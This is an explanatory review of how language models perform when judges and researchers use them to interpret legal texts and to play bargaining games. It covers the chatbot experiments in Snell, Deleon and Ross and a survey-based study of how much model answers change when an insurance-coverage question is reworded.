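# Language models in legal interpretation and strategic interaction: what the tests show and which uses they support

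## What legal interpretation and strategic play ask of a language model

A large language model ("model" for short) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Judges, lawyers and arbitrators now use models to read legal texts and argue cases, and companies and wargamers use them to bargain and plan against opponents. How well a model does either job depends on what the job requires, and the two jobs differ more than they seem to.

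Suppose a city ordinance reads, in full, "All vehicles are prohibited from Lincoln Park." May an ambulance drive in? *Vehicles of Meaning* (Horn 1995) takes up this question, one of many variations on a rule that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous in 1958. Everyone can see the words and the ambulance, but people disagree about how the law applies. Now suppose a seller owns a machine worth 40 to her and must choose an asking price without knowing the most the buyer will pay. Only the buyer knows that figure, and he gains by keeping it from her.

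### From a legal text to a decision

Someone deciding the ambulance question starts by finding the law. *A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (Clark and Connolly, 2026) tells law students to check whether a legislature has repealed or amended the statute and whether courts have interpreted it. This research can settle the question, since the ordinance may have a definitions section that excludes emergency vehicles, or a second ordinance may let ambulances go anywhere.

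When a statute's wording doesn't settle a question, the reader needs a method of interpretation. Textualists go by the meaning the words had when the legislature enacted them, and refuse to look for unstated intentions. Intentionalists ask what the legislature meant to do, and consult records such as committee reports when the words leave doubt. Purposivists take a similar approach, but ask what aim reasonable legislators would have had. Pragmatists pick the reading with the best results. Most practitioners probably mix these approaches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, and theorists who favor mixing mostly haven't worked out what to do when the approaches conflict.

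Many US judges begin with a legal text's ordinary meaning, which is what it would mean to ordinary speakers of the language. They have long looked it up in dictionaries, and some now ask a model, as one judge did about the word "landscaping" in a dispute over a trampoline. Asking a model what a contract, statute or other legal text means is called generative interpretation. Ordinary meaning does not always govern, though. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) points out that words such as "trespass" and "contract" have a legal sense that differs from the everyday one. A statute on tax or telecommunications may also use a word the way the trade uses it.

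The reader then applies the meaning to the facts, and a word that seemed clear can turn out not to be. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings ("harmful" may refer to bodies, feelings or reputations), while a vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries ("tall"). Hart's "vehicle" is mainly a case of vagueness. It has a core of cases that nobody doubts, such as an ordinary car, surrounded by what Hart called a penumbra of debatable ones, such as bicycles and roller skates.

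A judge also has to give reasons, so the driver who loses can see which step went against him and appeal it. An AI judge, a model that decides legal disputes, would have to do all of this. Reporting what "vehicle" ordinarily means is only one part, and doing it well is little evidence that a model can do the rest.

### Why hard cases often have no agreed answer

Lawyers read statutes using rules of thumb called canons, but these do not settle whether the ordinance applies to the ambulance. The omitted-case canon prevents a court from adding to what the text states or reasonably implies. The ordinance has no exception for emergencies, so this canon keeps the ambulance out. The rule against absurdity lets a court depart from the ordinary meaning where it leads to a manifestly absurd result, and letting a patient die because the ambulance cannot enter may well qualify. Clark and Connolly warn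 that a canon often has an opposite, and they cite Judge Richard Posner's complaint that there is no canon for ranking the canons.

The disagreement extends beyond rules of thumb to whether a judge should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) answered Hart with an imaginary law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a late train at 3 a.m. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but is still awake. Only the passenger has broken the rule as worded, but the rule was meant to stop people from settling in for the night, as only the other man has done. Fuller suggested that a judge could free the passenger and fine the man with the blanket without being disloyal to the law.

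A formalist would fine the snoring passenger, because formalism means deciding by the stated legal rule and ignoring considerations outside it, such as sympathy and consequences. Schauer argues that although clear words sometimes produce a bad result, a legal system may accept it to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules to fit what they think best, perhaps mistakenly. So whether a model answers that the passenger should be fined or let off, nobody can mark the answer wrong without taking a side in a debate that is nearly seventy years old.

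Real courts split along similar lines, and Clark and Connolly work through two examples from the US Supreme Court. King v. Burwell (2015) asked whether people could get health-insurance subsidies through a federal marketplace, although the statute referred to "an Exchange established by the State". The majority reasoned from the plan of the whole act and allowed the subsidies. Justice Scalia, a textualist, thought the words ruled them out. The choice of method largely decided that case. It could not have done so in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), because the majority and the dissenters all argued as textualists. Justice Gorsuch held that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, discriminates because of sex. Justice Alito read the statute's words as people understood them in 1964 and reached the opposite conclusion.

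Legal rules still constrain interpretation. Hart thought that sceptics about rules focused too much on appellate cases, which are the ones worth contesting, and overlooked how many applications of a rule nobody disputes. A test for language models that uses only questions with clear answers will tend to leave out the hard cases, while one drawn from appellate courts will include far more of them than ordinary legal work does.

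### Why a good move depends on the opponent

In a strategic interaction, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) divides strategic thinking into forming beliefs about the other players, evaluating the available actions, and choosing one. A negotiation with more than one round also requires updating those beliefs, since each reply carries some information.

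The seller can work through these steps by hand. Suppose the machine is worth 40 to her, and she believes that the buyer's limit is between 50 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that he will accept any price up to his limit. If she asks 50, she is certain to sell and gains 10. If she asks 90, a sale would gain her 50, but the chance of one is only one in five, so her average gain is again 10. For any price p in the range, her expected gain is (p − 40) × (100 − p)/50. This is highest at p = 70, where she has a 60% chance of gaining 30, or 18 on average.

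If he refuses, she infers that his limit is below 70, and the same calculation over the range from 50 to 70 gives a new best price of 55. But a buyer who expects her to lower the price has a reason to refuse 70 even if his limit is 80, since he gains 10 by accepting and 25 by waiting. If she suspects he is doing this, she learns far less from his refusal, and 70 may have been the wrong opening price. Her arithmetic was correct, but it relied on a belief about how the buyer behaves, and a different price is best against a buyer who behaves differently.

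A small game, written out in full, is enough to define the standard terms. A seller and a buyer each choose simultaneously whether to hold firm or give way. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer holds firm | Buyer gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds firm** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Seller gives way** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the player expects the others to do. The seller's best response is to give way if she expects the buyer to hold firm, which gets her 1 instead of 0, and to hold firm if she expects him to give way, which gets her 5 instead of 3. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game, the seller holding firm while the buyer gives way is an equilibrium, and so is the buyer holding firm while the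 seller gives way. If both give way, each gets 3, but this is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by holding firm instead.

The game has one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random among actions with fixed probabilities. If the buyer holds firm two-thirds of the time, the seller gets an average of 5 × 1/3 = 5/3 from holding firm and 1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 5/3 from giving way. If she also holds firm two-thirds of the time, neither player can gain by changing strategy.

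An equilibrium strategy may not be the best choice against an opponent who does not play the equilibrium. Against a buyer who always gives way, a seller who sticks to the two-thirds mixture averages about 4.3 when she could get 5. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli raise this as a problem for tests of models, and one of the games they use illustrates it. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. With a fraction of two-thirds, the equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But in a large group, a player who expects the others to average 50 should pick about 33, a player who expects 33 should pick about 22, and a player who picks 0 against such opponents will usually lose. Picking 0 is also not much evidence of strategic reasoning, because the game is famous and a model may have learned the solution from a textbook.

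### What a tester can compare an answer with

The most convenient standard is an official answer, such as an exam key or a court's judgment, because it has authority and is easy to score against. But this scoring marks the losing side of a close case as wrong, so a model that sided with Justice Scalia's dissent in King v. Burwell would score zero on that question however well it argued. Official answers also go out of date. Until the Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine in 2024, US courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Every exam key that relied on the doctrine is now wrong. Old answers carry a risk of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

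Experts can give credit to a good argument that lost in court. They often grade from a list of criteria, and testers then report a criterion pass rate (the share of individual criteria that the answers meet), an all-pass rate (the share of tasks on which an answer meets every criterion), or both. The two rates can differ widely. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 criteria of a task only about 36% of the time. Experts are expensive and they disagree, so testers often use a model grader, a language model that scores the output of other models. Computer scientists call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", whether or not the task involves courts. The grader may apply a criterion such as "persuasive" differently from the way the experts intended. Even when experts agree unanimously, their judgment is poor evidence of how people without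 legal training would read a text.

Surveys of lay readers can test claims about ordinary meaning, because those are claims about how people use words, but they cannot establish what the law is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the linguistic meaning of a provision from what the provision contributes to the law, and treats any claim that the two are the same as controversial and in need of argument. Survey answers also vary. If 60 of 100 readers think a rule against vehicles in a park covers an ambulance and 40 do not, a model that answers only "yes" agrees with the majority but does not report the split.

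Games offer a mathematical optimum, which is the most exact standard of all. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli compute how much payoff a model loses by not choosing the best response to its conjecture, their word for a belief about how the other players will act. But the optimum is only as good as the payoffs, rules and beliefs used to calculate it. A tester can know the best move in the table above without knowing whether real bargaining resembles the table. And when a game has several equilibria, as this one does, calculating them does not determine which one the players should expect.

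### A score, an ability and a use

Reports about models often merge the claims that a model scored well, that it reasons well, and that it is fit for a given use.

A score describes how a model performs inside a test harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, rules and menus of moves that testers use to run it. For example, a model playing a national leader in a simulated nuclear crisis cannot propose a compromise if it must pick from a fixed menu that lacks one. Scores are also affected by prompt sensitivity, which means that a model's answer changes when the same question is worded differently. A model should give the same answer to "Does the ban cover ambulances?" and "Are ambulances covered by the ban?" If it doesn't, its score depends partly on which wording the testers used.

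Inferring an ability from a test score requires an argument. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability at the task is. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe how it can fail in the definition of the ability, the choice of tasks, the scoring, or the conclusions researchers draw. They also note that for many abilities, how the answer is reached matters as much as the answer. This is true of law because reasons are part of the decision, and a model that recalls a holding from its training data has not interpreted anything.

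Comparing tests with each other is a partial check on what they measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz. Otherwise the mathematics tests may measure only a general skill at taking tests. The same check would make sense for tests of legal reasoning or bargaining. Low scores also need careful interpretation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model may fail a question about a contract because it got the required answer format wrong.

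Whether a model is fit for use depends as much on the setting as on the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects a universal accuracy threshold, and its considerations include whether people can detect the errors and reverse their consequences. A model that reads nine clauses in ten correctly might help a lawyer who wants a list of possible readings and will check each one. The same model would be unacceptable as the final decision-maker on an eviction. Even perfect accuracy might not be enough, since judges are identifiable people whose rulings others can contest and appeal, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that interpretation by a model typically lacks those safeguards.

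### Which model, and when

Results also depend on the kind of model. Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science to the extra computing power used for these steps. It also describes capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems excel at some hard tasks but fail at simpler ones. A failure by an older model without this training is therefore weak evidence about how a current reasoning model would perform, but improvement in mathematics does not guarantee improvement in reading contracts.

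The date a model's training data ended can affect its answers and its test results. A model whose training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled Chevron will treat the doctrine as good law unless someone supplies the newer decision. If the training data includes a judgment, the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Interpreting a result requires knowing the exact version tested, whether it reasoned before answering, what it could look up, and when its training data ended. Objections about the task hold up better over time than objections about a model's skill, because better models will not by themselves produce an agreed answer to the ambulance question.

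## Judges who asked chatbots what words mean

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a family's trampoline level with their lawn. He dug a pit and drained it, built concrete-block retaining walls, and topped them with a wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood. Her father sued the family and then Snell. Snell's insurer, United Specialty, refused to defend him. His policy covered only injuries that arose from his landscaping work, and it did not define "landscaping."

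In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), three judges of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for the insurer without deciding what the disputed word means. Snell had ticked "No" on his insurance application beside a question about building recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

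Judge Kevin Newsom joined that ruling and added a concurrence, a separate opinion that sets no precedent. He is a textualist who starts from ordinary meaning. He had spent hours on the meaning of "landscaping" before the application form made the question unnecessary. One dictionary definition tied the word to altering the plant cover, which would exclude walkways and accent lights. Another required an improvement in appearance, so regrading a yard to keep water away from the house wouldn't count. Photographs of the trampoline pit did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted his gut reaction.

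Half as a joke, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The answer covered changes to land "for aesthetic or practical purposes," such as adding paths, fences and water features, and it matched Newsom's sense of how people talk. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT said yes. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, said it depended on whether one defined the word broadly or narrowly, and that there was "no right or wrong answer." Later accounts have missed this difference. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), a long critique of asking chatbots what words mean, reports that both chatbots said yes, but the appendix to Newsom's opinion shows that only ChatGPT did.

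Newsom came to think his second question was a mistake. In his view, a model should report how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and the judge should apply the word to the facts.

### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom returned to the subject about three months later, in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store, pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter and leaving about a minute later. The record contains no evidence that he touched the cashier. US sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and Deleon argued that he had not. The court had previously applied the increase whenever a robber left the victim no alternative but to comply. Those decisions bound the panel, so Deleon lost, although all three judges thought the court had misread the phrase.

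No reputable dictionary that Newsom knew of defined the phrase "physically restrained." His colleague Judge Rosenbaum looked up the two words separately and combined the definitions. Newsom thought this worked well enough here but would fail for a phrase like "white noise." He asked ChatGPT and then Claude for the phrase's ordinary meaning, and both answers involved physical force or devices such as handcuffs. When he asked Claude again, the wording was slightly different. This unsettled him because a printed dictionary doesn't change between readings. So he asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, using the free versions and opening a new conversation each time.

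The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but they shared what Newsom called a "common core", the idea that physical restraint requires tangible force applied by a body or an object. On that reading Deleon did not physically restrain the cashier, which counts against the sentence that the court upheld. But the question did not include the gun, so Newsom had to apply the definition to Deleon's case himself. Some of Claude's answers listed blocking a person's path or confining someone to a specific space, and a prosecutor could argue that pointing a gun across a shop counter does both.

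In Deleon's case, the chatbots' answers matched the dictionaries and the views of all three judges, so they added little. "Landscaping" was a better test of the method because Newsom couldn't settle the word's meaning from dictionaries and needed help. The two chatbots gave him different answers to the main question.

### A dog in a hot car

Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the conviction 2–1 because prosecutors had proved neither the temperature inside the car nor any sign of heat distress in the dog. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented because he thought it was common knowledge that those conditions would harm a dog.

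Deahl asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in such a car is harmful, and the answer was a firm yes. He also asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, the facts of a 1970 case in which the same court had reversed a conviction, and the answer was that it depends. The contrast suited his argument, but he wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it can also name the forty-first element of the periodic table. He claimed only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. As Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, he was asking how the world works, not what a word means, so this was not really generative interpretation.

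Judge Shanker, who wrote for the majority, shared Deahl's doubts about ChatGPT and responded with his own query. The court had once held that a jury could not find a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid to be worth at least $1,000 without evidence of factors such as its mileage and maintenance. ChatGPT valued a car of that description at $3,000 to $5,000, which suggested that a confident answer from ChatGPT was a poor guide to what prosecutors have proved. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt," and ChatGPT replied that this depended on condition and mileage, much as the court had held. The two queries differed mainly in the question asked, and each judge got an answer that helped his side.

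No judge on the court rejected the practice outright. Judge Howard wrote separately to approve of both colleagues' experiments, because neither had let the chatbot decide the case. He warned about bias and confidentiality. For example, a judge who uploads briefs to a commercial chatbot might reveal who is sitting on a case before the court announces it.

Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law, according to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, practising lawyers in the United States were still discussing Newsom's first experiment. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an article published that August, calls his concurrence "remarkable" and describes models as useful, though subject to error and bias.

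### The case for asking

Newsom's main argument is that the ordinary-meaning rule depends on how people talk, and models learn from an enormous record of people talking. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on between 400 and 500 billion words, from sources ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip sites and comment threads. They include many uses of "landscaping" by contractors, advertisers, bloggers and hobby gardeners. Models can also use context to distinguish the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands. Newsom concludes that their predictions about words carry information about ordinary usage, and he wants judges to weigh them alongside dictionaries and the canons of interpretation.

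He relied partly on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who make a more practical argument. They argue that litigation is expensive and that judges who interpret contracts now depend on intuition and on a choice of dictionaries that they consider value-laden. A model, by contrast, is cheap, open to everyone, and able to process a whole contract together with the affidavits. They call the method "good enough for many cases" in which courts now use more expensive and perhaps less certain methods. They don't want robot judges, and they accept that the techniques still need refinement and validation. Some lawyers go further and ask models to decide whole cases.

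Newsom reads a chatbot's answer as he would a dictionary entry, but Arbel and Hoffman look at the probabilities behind it. One of their examples, which Grimmelmann and colleagues recount, is a prenuptial agreement that referred to "the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed." Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked which date counts if one spouse files for divorce, withdraws the petition, and files again a few years later. In a sentence answering the question, the model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and the word "first" 0.68%.

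### Would the answer come out the same?

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that two gaps must be closed before a court can rely on generative interpretation. The first, which they call the reliability gap, is that nobody has shown that the answers stay the same when irrelevant details change.

Some variation in chatbots' answers comes from how they produce text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule then picks one. After "have a nice," one OpenAI model gives "day" a probability of 47.7% and "weekend" 9.8%. A chatbot that always picks the most likely word will write "day" every time, while one that draws words in proportion to their probabilities will write it about half the time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. Newsom inferred that the free chatbots use a temperature above zero, which would explain why Claude reworded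 its answer. This variation does little harm if the substance stays the same, as it did across the thirty answers he collected.

Changes that reverse the answer are more serious. Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined Arbel and Hoffman's case studies, which they regard as the most careful in the field. They found that the results depended on the choice of model, the prompting strategy and minor details of implementation, and that changing some of these would have altered who won. Waldon and colleagues deliberately tried to produce biased answers. They found that extremely subtle differences in wording, which a judge might introduce without noticing, can lead a chatbot to opposite conclusions about ordinary meaning. The exchange over the Dodge Intrepid is a small example from a real court.

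Newsom's thirty queries only partly answer this criticism. He used different models and repeated the question, but he kept the wording fixed, so his experiment could not show whether rewording the question would change the answers. In his first concurrence, he had recommended that judges try several prompts and report the full range of results. Larger experiments test how often rewording changes an answer, including one built on 138 scenarios and another in which the law professor Jonathan Choi paraphrased the questions.

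### What the answer measures

Even an answer that never changed might measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this second gap, the epistemic one, to estimating the sun's surface temperature by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. The survey could be large and repeatable, but it would still measure only what those people believe.

A chatbot's training data includes examples of people both using words and talking about them. A contractor who lists a retaining wall under "landscaping" on an invoice is using the word, while a dictionary editor who defines it is talking about it. Newsom's argument from the breadth of training data depends on the examples of use, but a question such as "What is the ordinary meaning of this word?" tends to elicit the kind of text found in definitions. Waldon and colleagues warn that a model may therefore repeat what people say about words,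 which can differ from how they use them. They also reject as myths the claims that chatbots can accurately summarize their own training data and that developers optimize them to make correct statements about ordinary language.

The answers in the trampoline case fit this worry. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping as any activity that modifies "the visible features of an area of land," and ChatGPT and Bard both used those words in their definitions. This doesn't prove that either model was repeating Wikipedia. But if they were, Newsom had consulted a source that one party had already cited, and the billions of other words in the training data contributed much less than he supposed.

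Newsom's use of repetition raises a similar doubt. He reasoned that a survey of every speaker of American English would also produce varied answers around a common core, so the slight variation in the models' answers made him more confident in them. But the thirty answers came from only three models, and each model's ten answers are draws from one set of probabilities. Their agreement shows how concentrated those probabilities are, which may have little to do with how far people agree. The 94.72% in the divorce example has the same limitation, since it is the probability of a word in a sentence, not the share of readers who would understand the agreement that way. Arbel and Hoffman themselves caution against taking such figures literally.

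A court could make its results repeatable by settling on one model, one prompt wording and one temperature setting, but someone would then have to explain why that combination reveals ordinary meaning when others give different answers. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that each arbitrary choice makes the explanation harder to give.

Newsom accepted that the training data leaves out speech that never reaches the internet, and so may underrepresent poorer and rural communities. He also knew of no reliable way to restrict a chatbot to the English of 1787 or 1964, which a textualist reading an old law would need. Neither problem mattered much for Snell's 2017 policy, but the second would matter a great deal in a case like Bostock, where the judges disagreed about a 1964 statute.

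### Choices the judge still makes

Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object that consulting a model hides a judge's discretion. The judge picks the model, words the question, chooses whether to ask for a definition or how it applies to the facts, and decides which differences between answers matter. The result can look like a finding about the English language, even though other reasonable choices might have produced a different one.

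The proponents' best reply is that judges already make choices like these with their existing tools. Dictionary editors decide which uses to record and how to divide a word into senses. Judges then choose among dictionaries and, as Judge Newsom admits, rarely explain why. Corpus linguistics, which looks for patterns of usage in large collections of text, depends on which texts someone chose to include. Surveys of ordinary readers avoid some of these problems, but Newsom considers them wildly impractical for working judges. He thinks models give judges no more discretion than the older tools, and perhaps less, as long as judges publish every query and answer.

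This is a good reply to anyone who would ban chatbots but allow dictionaries. Disclosure also helps somewhat, since Newsom's appendix lets readers see that Bard did not say yes. But a less candid judge could leave unhelpful queries out of an appendix, and readers would not know. The losing side can also still check a dictionary, whereas Google had already replaced Bard by the time Newsom's opinion came out. And flaws in dictionaries are not evidence that a model measures ordinary meaning.

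A confident answer can also hide that a word has more than one ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate readings. When Newsom asked ChatGPT about "toboggan," it described only a sled, although in parts of the American South and Midland the word also means a knitted cap. He concluded that users should supply context, but a judge who has never heard of the cap would not know that any was missing. Asking again may not help, since a model can return the majority reading every time.

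Hiding a word's ambiguity can change who wins an insurance case. The Eleventh Circuit was prepared to treat "landscaping" as ambiguous and read it in Snell's favor, and he lost only because of his application form. If a chatbot had confidently answered "no" and a court had believed it, the ambiguity would no longer have counted in his favor.

Waldon and colleagues conclude that judges should not ask chatbots directly what legal texts mean. They see more promise in judges asking a model for arguments and readings that the parties may have overlooked, then verifying its specific claims independently. Bard's answer about the trampoline was useful in roughly this way, because it gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one, limited to planting and maintaining vegetation, that excluded it. Newsom would have known what to look for, though he would still have had to find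 evidence for one definition or the other.

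## Testing chatbot readings of insurance contracts against ordinary readers

If ordinary meaning is what ordinary people would take a text to mean, researchers can check a model's reading by asking them. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran what they describe as the most extensive experiment of this kind. They put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, worded each question nine ways, and compared the answers with those of about 1,340 US readers (the paper gives both 1,338 and 1,346).

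The disputes and the human answers came from a 2023 survey led by the linguist Brandon Waldon, a co-author of the new study. His team invented the disputes but based them on real policies. Each pairs a policy definition with a loss it may or may not cover. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)," and a minor accident damages his GPS navigation system. Readers could answer yes, no or "can't decide." Each dispute drew about 30 answers, and a typical reader judged about three disputes.

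### From a probability to a verdict

In another dispute, a sculptor named Belinda fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Her home insurance covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source," and gives a burst pipe and a faulty appliance as examples.

The researchers gave each model this story and the definition. They told it to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source" and asked whether Belinda was covered, yes or no. The prompt ended with "Final answer," which makes a model more likely to start its reply with "yes" or "no."

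They then looked at the probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. They added the probabilities of "yes," "Yes" and "YES," did the same for "no," and subtracted the second sum from the first. They counted a positive difference as "covered" and a negative one as "not covered."

For Belinda, GPT-4's probability for "yes" was 0.85 higher than its probability for "no". The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so GPT-4 must have given "yes" at least 0.85 and "no" less than 0.08. Only 17% of the human readers thought she was covered.

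To check the shortcut of reading only the first token, the researchers went through all 1,242 replies from one of the larger models by hand. In 1,217 of them, the first token gave the same verdict as the full text.

The paint example is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it appears. The prompt directed the model to the phrase "internal source," and a bathtub inside the house is plausibly one. The survey only asked people whether the policy covered the claim, and many may have said no because paint isn't water. The prompts and survey questions differed in this way for all 138 disputes, so models and people may sometimes have disagreed because they were answering slightly different questions.

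### Nine ways to ask the same thing

The simplest wording was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" The other eight asked the same question in different forms. One ended "no or yes," and one asked whether John was *not* covered. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or wasn't covered. Two offered the verdicts as options A and B, in either order.

Each of the 15 models judged each of the 138 disputes nine times. A perfectly consistent reader would give the same verdict every time, but in 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, the nine answers included both verdicts.

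That figure is correct but crude, because a single differing answer out of nine stops a pairing from counting as unanimous. Coin tosses would have produced about eight unanimous pairings, and the models produced nine. But GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, compared with about 25 expected from coin tosses. The other fourteen models reached that level in only 30% of their pairings.

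Some of the inconsistency probably arises because models favor one answer almost regardless of the question, not because their reading of a term like "accessory" changes. Suppose a model answers "yes" to all seven yes-or-no wordings and always picks the same letter on the other two. "Yes" means "covered" in four of the seven and "not covered" in three, so this model will split five to four on every dispute, whatever the policy says. The smallest instruction-tuned model in the test (one further trained to follow instructions) split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

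Some wordings also affected the verdicts more than others. When asked "Do you disagree with the statement that John is covered?", models gave the minority verdict (the one the same model gave less often for that dispute) in 61% of pairings, compared with 9% for the plain question. Four wordings, three of them built on "disagree" or "not," accounted for about two-thirds of all minority verdicts. Judges are unlikely to ask whether a chatbot disagrees that someone is not covered, and the researchers accept that this wording is hard for people too. The survey asked people the question in only one wording, so the models' inconsistency can't be compared with people's.

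When the researchers dropped those four wordings, GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all five remaining wordings in 92 of the 138 disputes. This slightly overstates GPT-4's consistency, because they dropped the wordings that had caused the most trouble. In the other 46 disputes, a third of the total, GPT-4's verdict still depended on changes as small as the order of the options or the insertion of "not."

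### How closely the models matched people

To compare models with people, the researchers plotted each model's probability difference against the share of readers who answered "covered" and fitted a straight line. R² is the proportion of the variation in readers' answers that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives each model's highest R² across the wordings, and its consistency. The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

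| Model | "Covered" verdicts on the plain question, of 138 | Disputes with the same verdict on at least 7 of 9 wordings | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 125 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 80 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 93 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 131 | 98 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3B, no instruction tuning | 127 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0 | 0.01 |

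In 84 of the 138 disputes, most readers thought the policyholder was covered. Three models gave the same verdict in all 138 when asked the plain question, so any agreement with readers was coincidental. Gemma's answers were more consistent than the large Llama model's but bore almost no relation to people's views. A judge who checked only whether a model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded could therefore trust the wrong model.

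Even the large Llama model's answers depended heavily on the question's wording. With the plain question, its R² was 0.52. When the researchers asked whether it disagreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, the relationship reversed, and the model tended to answer in favour of coverage in disputes where fewer people did. This would happen if the model overlooked the "not".

GPT-4's answers were closest to people's. The researchers used its probabilities to predict the majority's verdict and were right 83% of the time, while answering "covered" every time would have been right 61% of the time. However, they used the survey results to set the cut-off between verdicts at −0.25 instead of zero, so they counted some disputes as "covered" even though GPT-4 leaned towards "no." A judge who asks a chatbot gets a plain yes or no and has no survey to correct it with.

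GPT-4's probabilities also overstate how much people agree. On the fitted line, a GPT-4 probability of 100% for "no" corresponds to about 30% of readers answering "covered," so a lawyer would be wrong to present that "no" as near-unanimous public opinion.

Purushothama and colleagues think an error rate of about one in six defeats the purpose of an interpretive tool. Some of those errors may come from the survey, though. With 30 readers per dispute, a sample from an evenly divided public can easily split 60–40 in either direction, and a model that picks the minority side hasn't misread the public. The true error rate could also be higher than measured, because the survey came out in 2023 and its results may have been in the training data of every model except GPT-2.

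The choice of models limits the conclusion more than any of this. The researchers focused on models that had only pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) or pretraining followed by light tuning, to test Judge Newsom's argument in the trampoline case that models learn ordinary usage from the large amount of it in their training text. Of the 15 models, only GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) was commercial, and none was a reasoning model. The results are good evidence that training on a great deal of text isn't enough by itself, but much weaker evidence about chatbots in use today. The researchers say their figures may underestimate what models can do.

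The models in the experiment also had to apply a policy to facts, which Newsom had come to think a judge should do alone. He prefers to ask models only for a definition, so the results are less direct evidence about that use.

### Ten thousand paraphrases, and two friendlier results

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested the effect of rewording on the five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used to argue for generative interpretation. They had tried about 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each dispute, then measured how much a model's relative preference between the two readings changed. According to Purushothama and colleagues, it changed considerably, and it also depended on the model, how developers had trained it, and how Choi turned its output into an answer.

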